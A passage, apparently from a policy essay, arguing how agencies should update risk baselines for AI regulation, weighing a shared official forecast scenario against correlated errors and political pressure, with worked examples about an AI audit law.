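| Illinois's duty begins in January 2028 | A court, the state legislature or Congress stops or delays it |
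| Risk rises by one percentage point a year | A $1 billion incident occurs, or capabilities run six months ahead of or behind the forecast |
| An audit costs $5 million | The first ten audits average less than $3 million or more than $7 million |

Updates should be able to raise or lower the forecast of risk. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill but objects that more efficient training could let a leading model fall below the computing threshold. An update rule that could only lower the forecast would have a similar flaw.

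Opponents could also use frequent updates to delay a rule, since companies release new models every few months. To prevent this, an update should reopen the decision only if it changes which option looks best. Otherwise the agency can publish the new figures beside the old ones and continue. Publishing both also lets readers check that a change in the result came from new evidence about the baseline rather than an unannounced change to the policy.

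### A shared reference scenario

An agency is less able to choose a convenient baseline if someone else has already written it. The EU's Reference Scenario for energy, transport and climate policy partly limits this choice. Modellers prepare it with policymakers, national experts and companies, and update it regularly. It links models from several policy areas so that their assumptions are compatible. The European Commission recommends such scenarios because they make assessments more consistent, more transparent and cheaper to produce.

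An AI version could forecast capabilities, the price of computing and the number of developers above each legal threshold. It could also list the laws in force and count how many companies have audits. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would be well suited to produce the capability forecasts because it already tracks American and foreign models. King wants Congress to invest heavily in it and notes that the earlier Great American AI Act draft would have authorised $100 million a year.

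But a mistake shared by every agency could lead them all to reject a worthwhile law. Suppose the official scenario had risk rising one year too late, so that the chance of an incident was 1% in 2028 and 5% in 2032. Under Declining, the full audit law would then appear to prevent $212.5 million of harm instead of $275 million, and to have a net cost of $12.5 million instead of a net benefit of $50 million.

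A shared scenario can reduce the average number of errors while making it more likely that every agency is wrong at once. Suppose ten agencies each make their own forecast, with an independent 20% chance of getting it badly wrong. On average two will be badly wrong, and the chance that all ten are is about one in ten million. If they share a forecast with a 10% chance of being badly wrong, the average falls to one, but the chance that all ten are badly wrong rises to 10%.

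An official AI forecast would also be open to political pressure. A government that opposed regulation could weaken the case for every rule by lowering the risk forecast once. Companies would have influence too, because they would supply much of the data.

These problems strengthen the case for publishing several official scenarios and checking old ones against what happened. Agencies should also be free to depart from the official scenarios. The European Commission accepts different baselines when data have changed, new evidence has appeared or a model needs more detail, as long as officials acknowledge and justify any contradictions. An American agency could be required to show its results under the official scenarios and allowed to add a scenario of its own. If the results for the audit law differed, legislators could see whether the cause was the forecast of capabilities or the number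 of companies expected to keep hiring auditors.
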